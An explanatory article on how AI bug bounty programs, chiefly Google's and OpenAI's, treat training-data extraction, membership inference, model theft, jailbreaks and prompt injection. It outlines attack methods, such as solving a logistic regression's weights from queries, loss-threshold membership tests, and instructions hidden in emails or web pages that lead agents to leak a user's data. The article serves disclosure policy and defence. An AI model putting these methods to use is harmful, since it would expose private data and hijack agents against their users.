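# AI bug bounty programs and their treatment of training-data extraction and model theft

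## What reward programs pay for, and why these findings are hard to classify

A reward program, also called a bug bounty or vulnerability reward program (VRP), is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders for security flaws that they report under its published rules. These programs began with ordinary software, where a flaw is usually a mistake in code or configuration that lets someone read, change or disable something they should not have access to. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted them, and researchers now report less familiar findings, such as passages of training data that a model has reproduced, a working copy of the model itself, or an answer the model should never have given. Companies' rules differ considerably on whether such a finding earns money, thanks or nothing.

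In a vulnerability disclosure program (VDP), a company accepts reports under stated rules but pays nothing for them. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide that the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with the National Security Agency and counterparts in Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, describes the disclosure program as the foundation and payment as an extra that companies may consider. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors. About 40 percent ran a reward program, 16 percent ran a disclosure program, and 36 percent had no public channel; the rest published little more than a contact address. Only 18 percent mentioned AI flaws in their rules.

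### From submission to disclosure

Scope is the part of a program's rules that sets which products and kinds of finding the company accepts or rewards. The *Glossary* of HackerOne, a platform that hosts programs for many companies, uses an older, narrower definition, in which scope is a collection of assets such as websites and apps. That definition works well for a flaw in a particular place but less well for a chatbot, because a program can include the chatbot as a product and still exclude much of what researchers might report about it.

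A researcher submits a report that describes the flaw, gives steps to reproduce it and explains what an attacker could do with it. According to HackerOne's *Post-Submission Guide*, analysts from the platform or the company then triage the report, checking its validity, severity and scope. The guide gives provisional estimates of about two to four business days for this step and another four to ten days for the company's own team to confirm the impact. A report that passes goes to engineers for repair, although HackerOne's *Report States* allows for rare cases in which the company later reclassifies it as a duplicate or as merely informative. Triage has become harder. Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* describes both a flood of poor AI-assisted reports and a rising number of valid ones that models produce at machine speed.

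A flaw's severity rating reflects how much damage it could do and how likely someone is to exploit it. Companies use the rating to decide what to repair first and, in a reward program, how much to pay. The company usually decides the final rating and can cap it in advance. HackerOne's *Defining Scope* describes a setting that limits the severity of any report according to the asset's risk profile.

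HackerOne lists four conditions for payment: the flaw must be in scope, it must be reproducible and previously unknown, the researcher must have followed the rules of engagement, and they must keep the finding confidential until the company approves publication. Some companies pay about two weeks after submission, while others pay only once they have fixed the flaw.

The last step is publication, if the company allows it. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. Companies on HackerOne choose among three settings. One lets a resolved report become public within 30 days if the company does not answer a request to publish, another keeps the report private until the company agrees, and the third rules out publication. CISA advises against blanket non-disclosure agreements and warns that long embargoes do not necessarily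 reduce risk, because someone else may find the same flaw in the meantime.

### The kinds of finding

Language models memorize some of their training text and can reproduce it. Training-data extraction means recovering that text by querying the model. For example, someone might type the opening of a stranger's email signature and get back the stranger's real phone number. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, reports that extraction succeeds more often when the attacker starts with specific and complete information, and that larger models are more prone to exact reproduction.

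Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in a model's training data, without recovering the record. For example, if an insurer already holds a customer's file and establishes that a hospital used it to train a model on patients with a rare disease, the insurer learns that the customer has the disease. One of the most common methods uses the model's loss on a record, which measures how badly the model predicts it. Training lowers the loss on records in the training set, so the attacker guesses "member" whenever the loss falls below a threshold, such as the average loss on training examples.

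Model theft covers every way of obtaining a confidential model's weights, its architecture or a working copy. (The weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model outputs.) When the thief uses only ordinary queries, the theft is model extraction. Take a lender whose website returns the probability p that an applicant will repay, and suppose that the underlying model is a logistic regression on n facts about the applicant, x₁ to xₙ. Then

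ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

which is linear in the n + 1 unknowns. Anyone who submits n + 1 suitably different applications can solve for every weight. Large neural networks do not give way so neatly. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that exact extraction is impossible and that even a functionally equivalent model is, in the worst case, computationally prohibitive to extract. Researchers have nonetheless recovered parts of production language models through queries alone.

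A thief may not need a model's exact weights and may instead make a functional copy, a second model that behaves like the target. For example, a startup could send a million sentences to a rival's translation service, train its own model on the answers, and end up with a translator of similar quality. Weight exfiltration means breaking into the systems that store the weights, as when an intruder logs in to a storage server with an engineer's stolen password and copies the file. This is an ordinary security breach, so a conventional bug bounty program can handle the underlying flaw without special rules for AI.

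The remaining category is the model-behavior finding, a report that a model produces or does something it should not. A shop's chatbot inventing a refund policy is a mild case. A jailbreak can be a serious one. It is an input that makes a model ignore its content restrictions, often by presenting a forbidden request as role-play.

### Why a permitted query makes an awkward bug

An ordinary bug might let a customer see somebody else's invoice by changing the invoice number in a web address. The customer has broken an access rule, the trick works every time, and a developer can fix the bug by adding the missing check. Training-data extraction, membership inference and model extraction differ from this in all three respects.

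The attacker uses the service as the company offers it. In a Microsoft reference for classifying machine-learning threats, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) defined model stealing as recreating a model "by legitimately querying it". Each request can be within the rules, and the harm comes from combining thousands of answers. Demonstrating such attacks is also hard to reconcile with the usual code of conduct for researchers. CISA suggests that a policy should limit exploitation to the minimum needed to confirm a flaw, and its examples of conduct to prohibit include copying data and repeatedly accessing the system. A researcher can hardly show that training data can be extracted from a model without doing both.

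The results are also matters of degree. Membership inference yields a guess with an error rate. Vassilev and colleagues note that email addresses can be extracted from certain models at rates above 8 percent, but the answers may attach an address to the wrong owner and are unreliable in other ways. An outsider can sometimes match recovered text against the public web, but only the company can check the training set. There is no natural point at which a similar model becomes a functional copy. HackerOne's condition that a flaw be reproducible and previously unknown is easy to apply to the invoice bug. It is much harder to apply when a model outputs a memorized passage on one attempt in fifty and the company has known for years that its models memorize. It is unclear whether the next passage would count as a new flaw or a duplicate.

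The difference matters most for repair. To remove a record's influence with certainty, a company must retrain the model from scratch or from an earlier checkpoint. Approximate "unlearning" takes less computation but gives weaker guarantees. Differential privacy, a family of methods that add calibrated noise, is applied in advance and limits what anyone can learn about one record. In its pure form, no outcome may be more than e^ε times as likely with the record in the data as without it. A small ε protects well but reduces accuracy, so organizations often choose a large one. The 2020 US census release used ε = 19.61, for which e^ε exceeds 300 million. The bound describes the worst case, and real protection may be far better, though Vassilev and colleagues point out that it is difficult to estimate how much. Differential privacy also offers no guarantee against model extraction, since it protects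 the data and not the model.

Most defenses against extraction involve changing the interface. A company can cap the number of queries, watch for suspicious patterns or return less detail. If the lender's website answered only "approve" or "decline", an attacker could no longer solve the equation above in one step, but a patient one could still train a functional copy on the decisions. Determined and well-funded attackers can get around such limits, which also deprive honest customers of useful features.

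There is a reasonable argument that these findings need no special treatment. On what Piao and colleagues call an outcome-oriented view, the mechanism matters less than whether the attacker violated a security property, so a leak of private data counts the same whether it came through a database command or a prompt. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, leans the other way, arguing that vulnerabilities in these models are often harder to identify precisely because the models are shaped by data rather than a programmer's logic. The outcome-oriented view seems right for a recovered phone number, because a third person has plainly lost some privacy. It is less helpful for a functional copy of a model, because every query was allowed and the loss is a commercial secret of uncertain extent.

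Vendors' written rules do not show a general refusal to accept AI findings. Among the policies that Piao and colleagues examined, model extraction was in scope nine times and out of scope once. Jailbreaks were in scope three times out of eleven, and false statements by a model once out of seven. These counts are small and cover written policies, not payments. The tally does not list training-data extraction separately. A report of it could fall under inference, data leakage or information disclosure, which shows why such findings are hard to classify. When vendors gave reasons for excluding AI findings of any type, eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven called the result expected behavior, five cited poor reproducibility and two said no patch was possible. The last reason is open to dispute, at least for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is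 Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

### Accepted, paid, authorized

Scope rules often don't distinguish between whether the company accepts a report, whether it pays for the report, and whether the researcher had permission to do the testing, even though the answers can differ.

HackerOne's settings treat scope, bounty eligibility and permission separately. A company can list an asset as out of scope, in which case researchers cannot submit reports on it. It can instead leave the asset in scope but ineligible for a bounty, so that researchers can submit reports but know beforehand that they won't be paid. Permission comes from a safe harbor, which is a vendor's promise not to take legal or account action against research that follows its rules. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* provides one standard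 text for conventional security research and another for AI research. Adopting either one "does not change the program scopes".

A written policy can tie scope, rewards and legal protection together. At the code-hosting company GitHub, one sentence makes any unlisted domain out of scope, ineligible for rewards and uncovered by the legal safe harbor. This causes little trouble for domains, because researchers can check the list and avoid any that aren't on it. With kinds of finding, however, a researcher may learn which category the work belongs to only after doing it, because nobody can know before sending a query whether the model will return public text, a private record or something harmful. CISA's sample safe-harbor wording makes permission depend on a good-faith effort to comply with the policy, which leaves doubt about whether it covers testing that the policy excludes. Barton-Cooper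 and Gleave see this doubt in practice with jailbreaks, where probing for harmful output breaches the developers' usage policies and the safe harbor may not clearly apply because security channels often exclude the subject.

Programs that do sort these findings rely mainly on four tests. The main test for recovered training data is sensitivity, and a confidential or personal record counts for more than text anyone could find online. For a stolen model it is exactness, and the actual weights or architecture count for more than a second model that gives similar answers. The third test is harm to another user, which means that the finding reaches someone else's account or data rather than staying inside the researcher's own session. The fourth is fixability, which favors a flaw that engineers can close with a specific change over one that would take retraining or open-ended research. These tests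 can conflict. For example, a stranger's phone number recovered from training data is sensitive and harms someone else, but it may also be among the hardest things to fix.

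## Google: from the 2023 criteria to the dedicated AI program

Google's rules apply two of those tests, sensitivity and exactness, in nearly the same words. On October 26, 2023, Google (2023) published criteria for bug reports about its AI products, following voluntary commitments that it and other companies had made at the White House that July. *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI* (Richardson and Hansen, 2023) announced the change as a bug bounty program specific to generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content. But Google put the criteria in an existing program for abuse of its products, where they stayed until it opened a separate AI program in October 2025.

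The parent program suited the subject. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. Abuse risks are "often inherent to product features", a phrase that Piao and colleagues used as the title of their survey. Unlike a security flaw, which needs a fix, the usual remedy for an abuse risk is to keep the feature and add a safeguard against exploitation at scale. Training-data extraction and model extraction both fit this description because they work through permitted queries.

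### The 2023 criteria line by line

The criteria cover five kinds of attack, followed by a few general lines. Crisp and Keller (2023) write in *Establishing Reward Criteria for Reporting Bugs in AI Products* that the criteria drew on the work of Google's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses before outsiders do.

In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as an email that tells the recipient's AI assistant to delete files. Google accepted reports of injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the victim's account or assets, and of injections into tools whose responses are used to make decisions about other users. It accepted extraction of a model's preamble (the hidden text that sets up a chatbot before the user types anything) only if the preamble held sensitive information. Jailbreaks,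 false statements and offensive output "in your own session" were out of scope, and Google asked people to report them through a separate channel.

A training-data extraction attack qualified if it reconstructed training items that leaked "sensitive, non-public information", but not if the information was nonsensitive or public. This exclusion makes sense for text such as the opening of a famous speech, which a model can recite with little loss of privacy to anyone. But a great deal of training text comes from the public web, and some of it is sensitive. A home address that someone once posted on an obscure forum is technically public, but a model that repeats it to strangers may still do harm.

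The rule also makes it hard to prove that a finding is eligible. An outsider who suspects that a passage is memorized will usually search the web for the same text. A match is good evidence that the model did not invent the passage, but it also shows that the passage is public, which puts the finding out of scope. If there is no match, the passage may be private training data or the model may have invented it, and the researcher often cannot tell which. Google can check its training set, but the researcher has to submit the report without knowing whether anyone there will.

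Google's description of this attack also contains a mistake. It defines training-data extraction as the reconstruction of verbatim training examples, then adds "Also called membership inference", a line that Crisp and Keller repeated two months later. Membership inference is a different attack, which tells the attacker only whether a record they already hold was in the training data. That answer gives at most one bit of information. Extraction recovers the record itself, which can contain much more. For example, a ten-digit phone number carries log₂(10¹⁰), or about 33 bits, if all 10¹⁰ possible numbers are equally likely.

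Membership inference and training-data extraction are distinct but related. If an attacker knew all of a training record except the last four digits of a phone number, a perfect membership test would let them extract the number by trying all 10,000 completions and keeping the one that came back positive. Actual tests make errors, and one that wrongly flagged 1 percent of non-members would return about 100 false numbers alongside the true one. Extraction attacks can also use membership inference to separate memorized passages from invented ones. This overlap may be why the terms appear on the same line.

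The insurer that identified a customer's rare disease learned something sensitive and non-public without reconstructing anything. Because of this confusion, a researcher who demonstrated the same thing on a Google model might expect a reward after reading the definition, even though the line on what is in scope covers only attacks that reconstruct items.

For model theft, Google accepted attacks that extracted the "exact architecture or weights" of a confidential or proprietary model. It excluded imprecise extraction and any extraction from a model that was not confidential. A functional copy therefore did not count. This definition is narrower than common usage. *Model extraction and theft*, a reference page that collects definitions, cites the attack catalog MITRE ATLAS, which describes how adversaries may extract "a functional copy of a private model".

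An advantage of requiring exactness is that Google can check it. An engineer can compare submitted weights with the stored ones but has no such test for a functional copy. However, queries alone can rarely meet the requirement if it is read literally. Enough queries can determine the weights of a logistic regression, such as the lender's in the earlier example, because it has only one possible set. But a neural network's hidden units can swap places without changing any answer, provided that their connections move with them. A layer of h units has h! such orderings, or 3,628,800 for only ten units, and no number of queries can reveal which one Google has stored. A sensible panel would overlook the difference, but the word "exact" still fits a copied file much better than a reconstruction.

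Google's general definition of abuse supports the opposite conclusion. In one of its examples, a social network app lets people look up which of their contacts have accounts. Without a limit on lookups, a spammer could use this harmless feature to build a large database of users, so the missing limit is an abuse risk that qualifies for a reward. Someone who builds a functional copy of a model through unlimited queries exploits much the same weakness. The difference may be that the spammer's database harms users, while the copy mainly harms Google.

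Whether the other two kinds of attack qualified depended on their consequences. Planting a trigger that changes a model's behavior, or tampering with its training data, qualified only if the model's output then changed a victim's account or data. An input that produced a bizarre misclassification qualified if an attacker could reliably use it to get past a security control, but not if it had no plausible route to harm.

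Google's general criteria also covered any other flaw that clearly met its usual standard for a security or abuse issue. They excluded issues Google already knew about, harmful uses of AI that other tools already made possible, and output that appeared to infringe copyright. The copyright exclusion covers some cases of memorization. A model that recites a chapter of a published novel has reproduced training text, but the finding does not qualify, both because the text is public and because the complaint is about copyright. An unpublished manuscript would be a harder case because it is non-public and arguably sensitive to its author, but Google could still have treated the report as a copyright matter.

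### The old payment grid

A finding that passed these criteria went to a reward panel, which set the amount mainly by rating the attack's impact and its probability.

| | High impact | Medium impact | Low impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High probability** | up to $13,337 | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 |
| **Medium probability** | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 | $100 to $500 |
| **Low probability** | $1,337 | $100 to $500 | hall-of-fame credit, no money |

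Impact meant the potential for privacy violations, financial loss and other harm to users, and the number of users at risk. The panel judged probability by what the attacker needed beforehand, such as a victim's ID or access to the victim's device, and by how likely the victim was to notice. It could also pay more for unusually clever or severe findings, split one report into several bugs, or give a single reward for several closely related reports.

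If someone found a prompt that made a Google model output private phone numbers from its training data, the probability would be high, because the people affected could not notice and an attacker would need only the prompt. If the method exposed a great many people's numbers, the impact might also be high, and the reward could approach $13,337. If it produced one person's number and could not be repeated for anyone else, the impact would probably be low and the reward $1,337. Ten more numbers from the same prompt might not increase the reward, since the panel could treat them as one finding.

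Google's rules of conduct made the larger reward hard to earn. Researchers were to target only their own accounts and "never attempt to access anyone else's data", but a report about memorized private data is most convincing when the data belong to someone else. A careful researcher could follow the rule by looking for their own details in the model's output, or by stopping the first time someone else's data appeared by accident. Neither approach gives strong evidence of high impact on a grid that factors in the number of users at risk.

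Model theft fitted the grid poorly for another reason. The grid mostly measured harm to users, although Google wrote in the criteria that it placed "a high priority" on protecting its models because they often contain sensitive intellectual property. The panel could have counted the loss of a model as a financial loss, or used its discretion to pay more, but researchers could not tell from the published prices whether it would.

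### The dedicated program of October 2025

In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program on October 6, 2025. According to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, Google security engineering managers Jason Parsons and Zak Bennett conceded that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear" under the earlier arrangement. There had also been confusion over how Google handled AI-related abuse.

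The new program covers issues in which interaction with a large language model or another generative system is an integral part of the flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Researchers must verify their findings themselves and show a clear threat in plain language. One panel now reviews every report and grants the highest reward available across the security and abuse tables, so researchers don't risk losing money by choosing the wrong form.

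Google sorted qualifying findings into eight categories, which TechRadar lists as S1, S2 and A1 to A6. The letters apparently stand for security and abuse. The most serious category is rogue actions, in which an attack changes a victim's account or data with a clear security impact. Sensitive data exfiltration covers leaks of sensitive information without the user's approval.

SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes the remaining six. Phishing enablement means planting persistent web code that other users see on a Google-branded site, without a warning that a user wrote it. Model theft means exfiltrating a model's parameters, and context manipulation means making a lasting change to a victim's AI environment. The other three are persistent denial of service, unauthorized use of server-side features, and access control bypass, which means extracting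 data from a resource that should have been inaccessible.

Rewards depend on both the product and the category. The flagship tier contains the AI features of Google Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications, such as Gmail and Drive. The standard tier includes AI Studio, where developers try out Google's models, the coding agent Jules and the less central Workspace applications. Most other AI integrations fall into a third tier. SecurityWeek reports that rogue actions earn up to $20,000 in a flagship product and up to $15,000 in a standard one. Sensitive data exfiltration earns up to $15,000 in either tier and up to $10,000 in the third. Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000* gives a maximum of $5,000 for model theft, context manipulation and phishing enablement, and a lower maximum for access control bypass.

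These are base rewards. Google also adopted the bonuses for report quality and novelty from its main program, and VPNHub's *Google launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program* quotes the company as saying that the bonuses could raise a single reward to $30,000, which implies a combined increase of up to 50%. If the same increase applied to model theft, the maximum reward for a complete set of confidential parameters would be $7,500.

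On this scale, a leak of one user's sensitive data can earn three times as much as the theft of a model. The old grid allowed up to $13,337 for a theft that the panel rated high on both axes, so the reward appears to have fallen, though it is hard to be sure because the panel can draw on either table. The requirement also seems stricter. In 2023, extracting the exact architecture was enough to qualify. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the current wording as attacks that "exfiltrate complete, detailed, and confidential model parameters". The word "complete" appears to exclude an attack that recovers only one layer of a model, even perfectly, which affects whether some published attacks would qualify.

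The reward may be low because Google expects few flaws to fit the category. An intruder who uses a stolen password to copy weights from a storage server has not interacted with the model. Under Google's definition, that report would presumably go to its main program, where Google (2025) put the top reward at $151,515 after a revision in 2024. Someone who only sends queries is very unlikely to obtain the complete parameters of a large model. This leaves cases such as an AI agent that an attacker tricks into fetching the weight file, or an interface that returns parameters by mistake.

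The AI program's rewards seem to have stayed the same through 2026 while Google changed other programs. The forum essay still gives $20,000 as the maximum before bonuses. SecurityWeek reported that Google overhauled its Chrome and Android programs in response to AI tools that find vulnerabilities, and raised the top Android reward from $1 million to $1.5 million. On October 1, 2026, Google suspended its program for open-source software until 2027. According to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026), the company blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", and encouraged researchers to try its other programs. Flaws in open-source projects closely linked to Google's AI or cloud products already went to the AI or cloud program, so the AI program may now receive some of the reports that would have gone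 to the suspended program.

### Where memorized training data belongs now

The 2023 criteria had an entry for training data. The published accounts of the eight new categories contain neither such an entry nor a statement that Google has excluded these findings. A researcher who recovers a stranger's phone number from a Google model must therefore report it under a category that Google seems to have written for a different kind of finding.

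Sensitive data exfiltration is the category closest to training-data extraction. The forum essay describes it as the leak of a user's sensitive information without their permission and gives sensitive emails as an example. Typically, an attacker would manipulate an assistant with access to someone's mailbox into sending the contents elsewhere. In training-data extraction, the attacker instead obtains data the model has memorized in its weights, without touching anyone's account. The person concerned may never have used a Google product.

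There is still a good case for including memorized records. The stranger has lost the same privacy as the mailbox owner, and neither approved the leak. On that reading, reporting a memorized record could earn up to $15,000, somewhat more than the old grid's maximum. Access control bypass fits less well because the model is open to queries by design.

The essay also lists a category for other security or abuse issues, which Google rewards at its discretion. It replaces unauthorized use of server-side features, a category SecurityWeek had reported at the launch, so either Google revised its list or the essay condensed it. Researchers could at least report memorized data under the discretionary category, but they would not know beforehand whether the work could earn a reward. Under the 2023 criteria, they did know this for data that were clearly private.

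The difference could also affect which findings earn a reward. The 2023 test was whether the extracted information was sensitive and non-public. If exfiltration is now the only route to a substantial reward, a researcher may also have to show that there is a victim in Google's sense, perhaps a user of the product. Findings that expose private facts about people who never signed up for the product would then be the hardest to get rewarded, even though those people had the least say in what the model learned.

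### Why jailbreaks are still excluded

Google excluded content issues from the new program, including jailbreaks, false statements and alignment issues, where a model's behavior departs from what its developers intended. SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine also list prompt injections as excluded, while TechRadar lists them among the flaws the program covers. These accounts are compatible if an injection's effect determines whether it qualifies. The forum essay lists prompt injection as one cause of a rogue action. An injection that changes a victim's account can earn the top reward, while one that only makes the model produce odd text for the person who typed it is a content issue.

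SecurityWeek quotes Google as saying that a reward program isn't "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Such a program is meant to bring in reports of security and abuse problems and pay for them promptly. Google says content problems need long-term work and analysis of trends across many reports, so a single example seldom leads to a fix that could justify a payment. It asks people to report these problems through the feedback function in each AI product and to include the model, the context and other technical details.

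Much of this is persuasive. A language model can produce false or offensive sentences without limit, so a company that paid for each one would never stop paying. The open-source program was suspended because submissions had become easy to generate, and a chatbot's bad answers are very easy to generate. For hallucinations in particular, Google probably learns more from a thousand ordinary complaints than from one carefully written report.

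The argument is much weaker for a reusable technique that gets dangerous help out of a model. The forum essay objects that someone trying to build a biological or chemical weapon may need only one successful jailbreak, and that companies should at least pay for findings that give substantial help with such weapons or with cyberattacks. A feedback button gives a skilled researcher little reason to spend weeks looking for such a technique. The essay also points to bounties at Anthropic and OpenAI that pay for a jailbreak only if it makes the model answer a fixed set of dangerous questions. This gives the company a definite result to judge and avoids the flood of trivial examples.

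Under its abuse rules, Google rewards reports of a technique for manipulating Google Maps ratings with fake reviews that its systems fail to detect, but not a report that one business seems to have fake ratings. Google could treat jailbreaks the same way, paying for a method that works across many harmful requests and sending individual bad answers to the feedback channel. The lack of a quick fix doesn't settle whether jailbreaks should qualify, because the abuse program exists for risks that call for lasting safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also point out that defenders can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples, which strengthens the case for rewarding such methods.

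The essay goes too far in suggesting that a single successful attempt might be enough for a reward. This would bring back the problem that Google describes, since almost any model will produce something bad if people try often enough. Requiring the method to work repeatedly, on questions chosen in advance, would keep most of the benefit. Google has a good reason not to pay for individual bad answers, but it does not apply to methods that produce them reliably.

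### What Google has paid

In the first year of AI rewards, Google said it received more than 150 bug reports and paid over $55,000, or about $370 per report, counting unpaid ones. Google said one report in six led to key improvements. A live hacking event for products built on language models paid more per report, with more than $87,000 going to 35 reports, or about $2,500 each. In one of the findings Google highlighted from the event, a prompt injection led to the exfiltration of data from Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini.

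In April 2025, an invitation-only event in Tokyo, Google's first devoted to AI, produced over 70 reports and more than $400,000 in rewards, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. When Google announced the dedicated program in October, it said it had paid over $430,000 for AI findings since 2023. That total must leave out some rewards, probably from the events, because the first year and the two events alone come to more than $540,000.

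In 2025, Google paid $17.1 million across all its programs, of which about $890,000, or 5 percent, went to AI findings. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* attributes the full $890,000 to the AI program. heise online's *Google* report assigns $390,000 to it, and TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* assigns $350,000. The lower figures are more plausible because the program opened only in October, six months after the Tokyo event. Even $350,000 in under three months is several times what researchers earned outside the live event in the first year of the 2023 criteria.

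By comparison, Chrome accounted for over $3.7 million in 2025, cloud products for more than $3.5 million, and Android and Google's devices for about $2.9 million. The AI totals do not separate types of finding, so they don't show whether Google has ever paid a bounty for training-data extraction or model theft.

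## OpenAI: a security program, a safety program and the gap between them

On April 11, 2023, about six months before Google published its criteria, OpenAI launched a bug bounty program on Bugcrowd (OpenAI, 2023). Its approach was simpler than Google's: it covered conventional security flaws and left out most questions about model output. Rewards ranged from $200 for a minor flaw to $20,000 for an exceptional one. In March 2026, OpenAI added a second program for safety and abuse, which pays for several things the first excluded. It is still hard to tell which program a report of memorized personal data would belong in.

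### The 2023 rule on model output

The security program covered ChatGPT, the programming interface (API) through which other companies use OpenAI's models, and leaked API keys. SecurityWeek reported that it also covered assets of OpenAI's research organization and confidential corporate information exposed through outside services such as Google Workspace or Salesforce. A file of model weights an employee had left in a publicly shared folder would presumably have qualified. An intruder who logged in with an engineer's stolen password would have had a weaker claim, because TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd* lists attacks with stolen or leaked credentials among the exclusions.

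OpenAI was much stricter about model output. Issues with the content of prompts and responses were "strictly out of scope" unless they had an "additional directly verifiable security impact" on a covered service. For example, a prompt that made ChatGPT write malicious code would earn nothing, but one that made it reveal another customer's conversation could qualify.

OpenAI asked people to submit the excluded findings through a separate form so that its researchers could use them to improve the model, but it paid nothing for them. Piao and colleagues classed OpenAI as a "back channel" vendor, one that keeps AI issues out of its reward program but accepts them by another route.

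A memorized phone number appears in a model's response, so the exclusion seemed to cover it. A report of it might still have qualified under the exception, since revealing private data is a breach of confidentiality. But a researcher who cannot see the training set would struggle to meet the "directly verifiable" standard.

The rules of conduct made the evidence even harder to gather. According to gHacks' *OpenAI Bug Bounty Program*, researchers could not access or use other people's data or OpenAI's own confidential data. If a flaw exposed such data, they had to stop testing, report it immediately and delete every copy. They also had to keep the flaw confidential until OpenAI allowed publication. As under Google's similar rule, someone who recovered a stranger's phone number would have had only one record to report and then relied on OpenAI to find the exchange in its logs.

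### Are model problems discrete bugs?

OpenAI explained the exclusion by saying that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research and a broader approach. Piao and colleagues quote slightly different wording from 2025 that gives the same reason.

The argument has some force, because a reward program pays per flaw and the company therefore needs a way to count flaws. Ordinary bugs are easy to count, since one repair fixes each of them. A jailbreak depends on much of what the model has learned, so engineers may block one wording and find that twelve others still work. Nobody can be sure whether that is one flaw or thirteen. If the company pays for all of them, it keeps paying for a weakness it can't remove, but if it pays only for the first, later researchers get nothing for what may be real discoveries.

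Piao and colleagues add a comparison that supports the exclusion: nobody expects the maker of a spell checker to stop it from correcting the spelling in an abusive letter. The comparison seems right for rude output, since the user could have been rude without help, but it's less convincing for instructions that the user could not have written, because the model supplies the dangerous part.

The main reply is that a company can improve the safeguards around a model without repairing the model itself. Piao and colleagues say this view led Anthropic, a rival developer, to extend its bounty to jailbreaks. They are wary of it and liken it to an old habit of the software industry, which the security engineer Ross Anderson summed up as "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version three". They expect researchers to keep breaking defenses and vendors to keep adding new ones. If they are right, vendors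 have a reason to pay for reports of broken defenses, because a vendor has to know that a defense is broken before it can replace it.

OpenAI's argument is also weaker for extraction than for jailbreaks. If someone reconstructs part of a model from unnecessary numerical detail in its answers, engineers can remove that detail, a fix as discrete as any in a conventional program. With memorization, a company can quickly block a prompt that makes the model reproduce private text, but the text stays in the weights and a different prompt may extract it.

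The exclusion covered a large share of the problems that the public noticed. Piao and colleagues examined reported AI incidents up to the end of 2024 and found that OpenAI accounted for about a fifth of all references to companies and 26 percent of those concerning misinformation. ChatGPT's popularity and the press's interest in it probably explain some of this.

### Higher rewards within the same limits

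OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI*, published on March 26, 2025, announced that the company was raising its top reward from $20,000 to $100,000 for exceptional critical findings and adding temporary bonuses for particular kinds of report. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as a person at most tasks.)

Few researchers are paid anywhere near the maximum. The program had rewarded 209 reports by March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*. Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* put the total at 417 a year later, with an average payment of $590.95 over the previous three months. The fivefold increase in the maximum therefore mattered mainly for rare and severe flaws.

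The same 2025 announcement does mention training data, but as a topic for research grants. OpenAI listed "model privacy" among the priorities of its Cybersecurity Grant Program and defined it as making models more robust against unintended exposure of private training data. In two years, the program had reviewed more than a thousand applications and funded 28 projects. OpenAI also began to offer microgrants of API credits to help researchers test ideas quickly.

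A grant is a poor substitute for a bounty because applicants must propose the work in advance and persuade OpenAI to fund it, while a bounty is open to anyone who finds a flaw, even by accident. Someone who happens to see a stranger's medical letter in a ChatGPT answer could report it but would have no research project to propose. Still, offering grants fits OpenAI's view that such problems call for research, and funding a better defense may well do more good than paying for a hundred separate examples.

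OpenAI kept the same division in its rules for assigning CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) numbers, which identify flaws listed in a public catalog that security teams use. In its policy of November 20, 2025, OpenAI (2025) said it would assign these numbers to technical flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data. It excluded jailbreaks, false statements and other model behavior, and directed reports of them to "dedicated channels".

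Memorized personal data could fall on either side of that division, because it is content that a model produces and its release is also a loss of confidentiality. How it is classified may have little effect on the catalog, since OpenAI generally gives numbers only to flaws in software it distributes, not to problems on its own servers. Even an accepted report about ChatGPT's memorized data would probably not appear there.

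### The Safety Bug Bounty of March 2026

OpenAI opened its second program, the Safety Bug Bounty, on March 25, 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). It accepts reports of issues that pose a meaningful risk of abuse or harm, even if they do not qualify as security vulnerabilities. The safety and security teams both triage reports and can move them between the two programs.

Much of the new program concerns agents, AI systems that act for a user by browsing websites, running code or sending messages. In the first listed scenario, a prompt injection makes a victim's agent do something harmful or leak the victim's sensitive information. For example, an instruction hidden in a hotel's web page might make a browsing agent forward the user's recent emails to the attacker.

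The hijacking must work at least 50 percent of the time. This target is clearer than most rules about AI findings, but how strict it is depends on how many attempts OpenAI expects. Six successes in ten tries appear to meet it, but an attack with a true success rate of 40 percent has about a one in six chance of doing at least that well. Five successes in five tries are better evidence, because an attack that works exactly half the time has only a 1 in 32 chance of that result.

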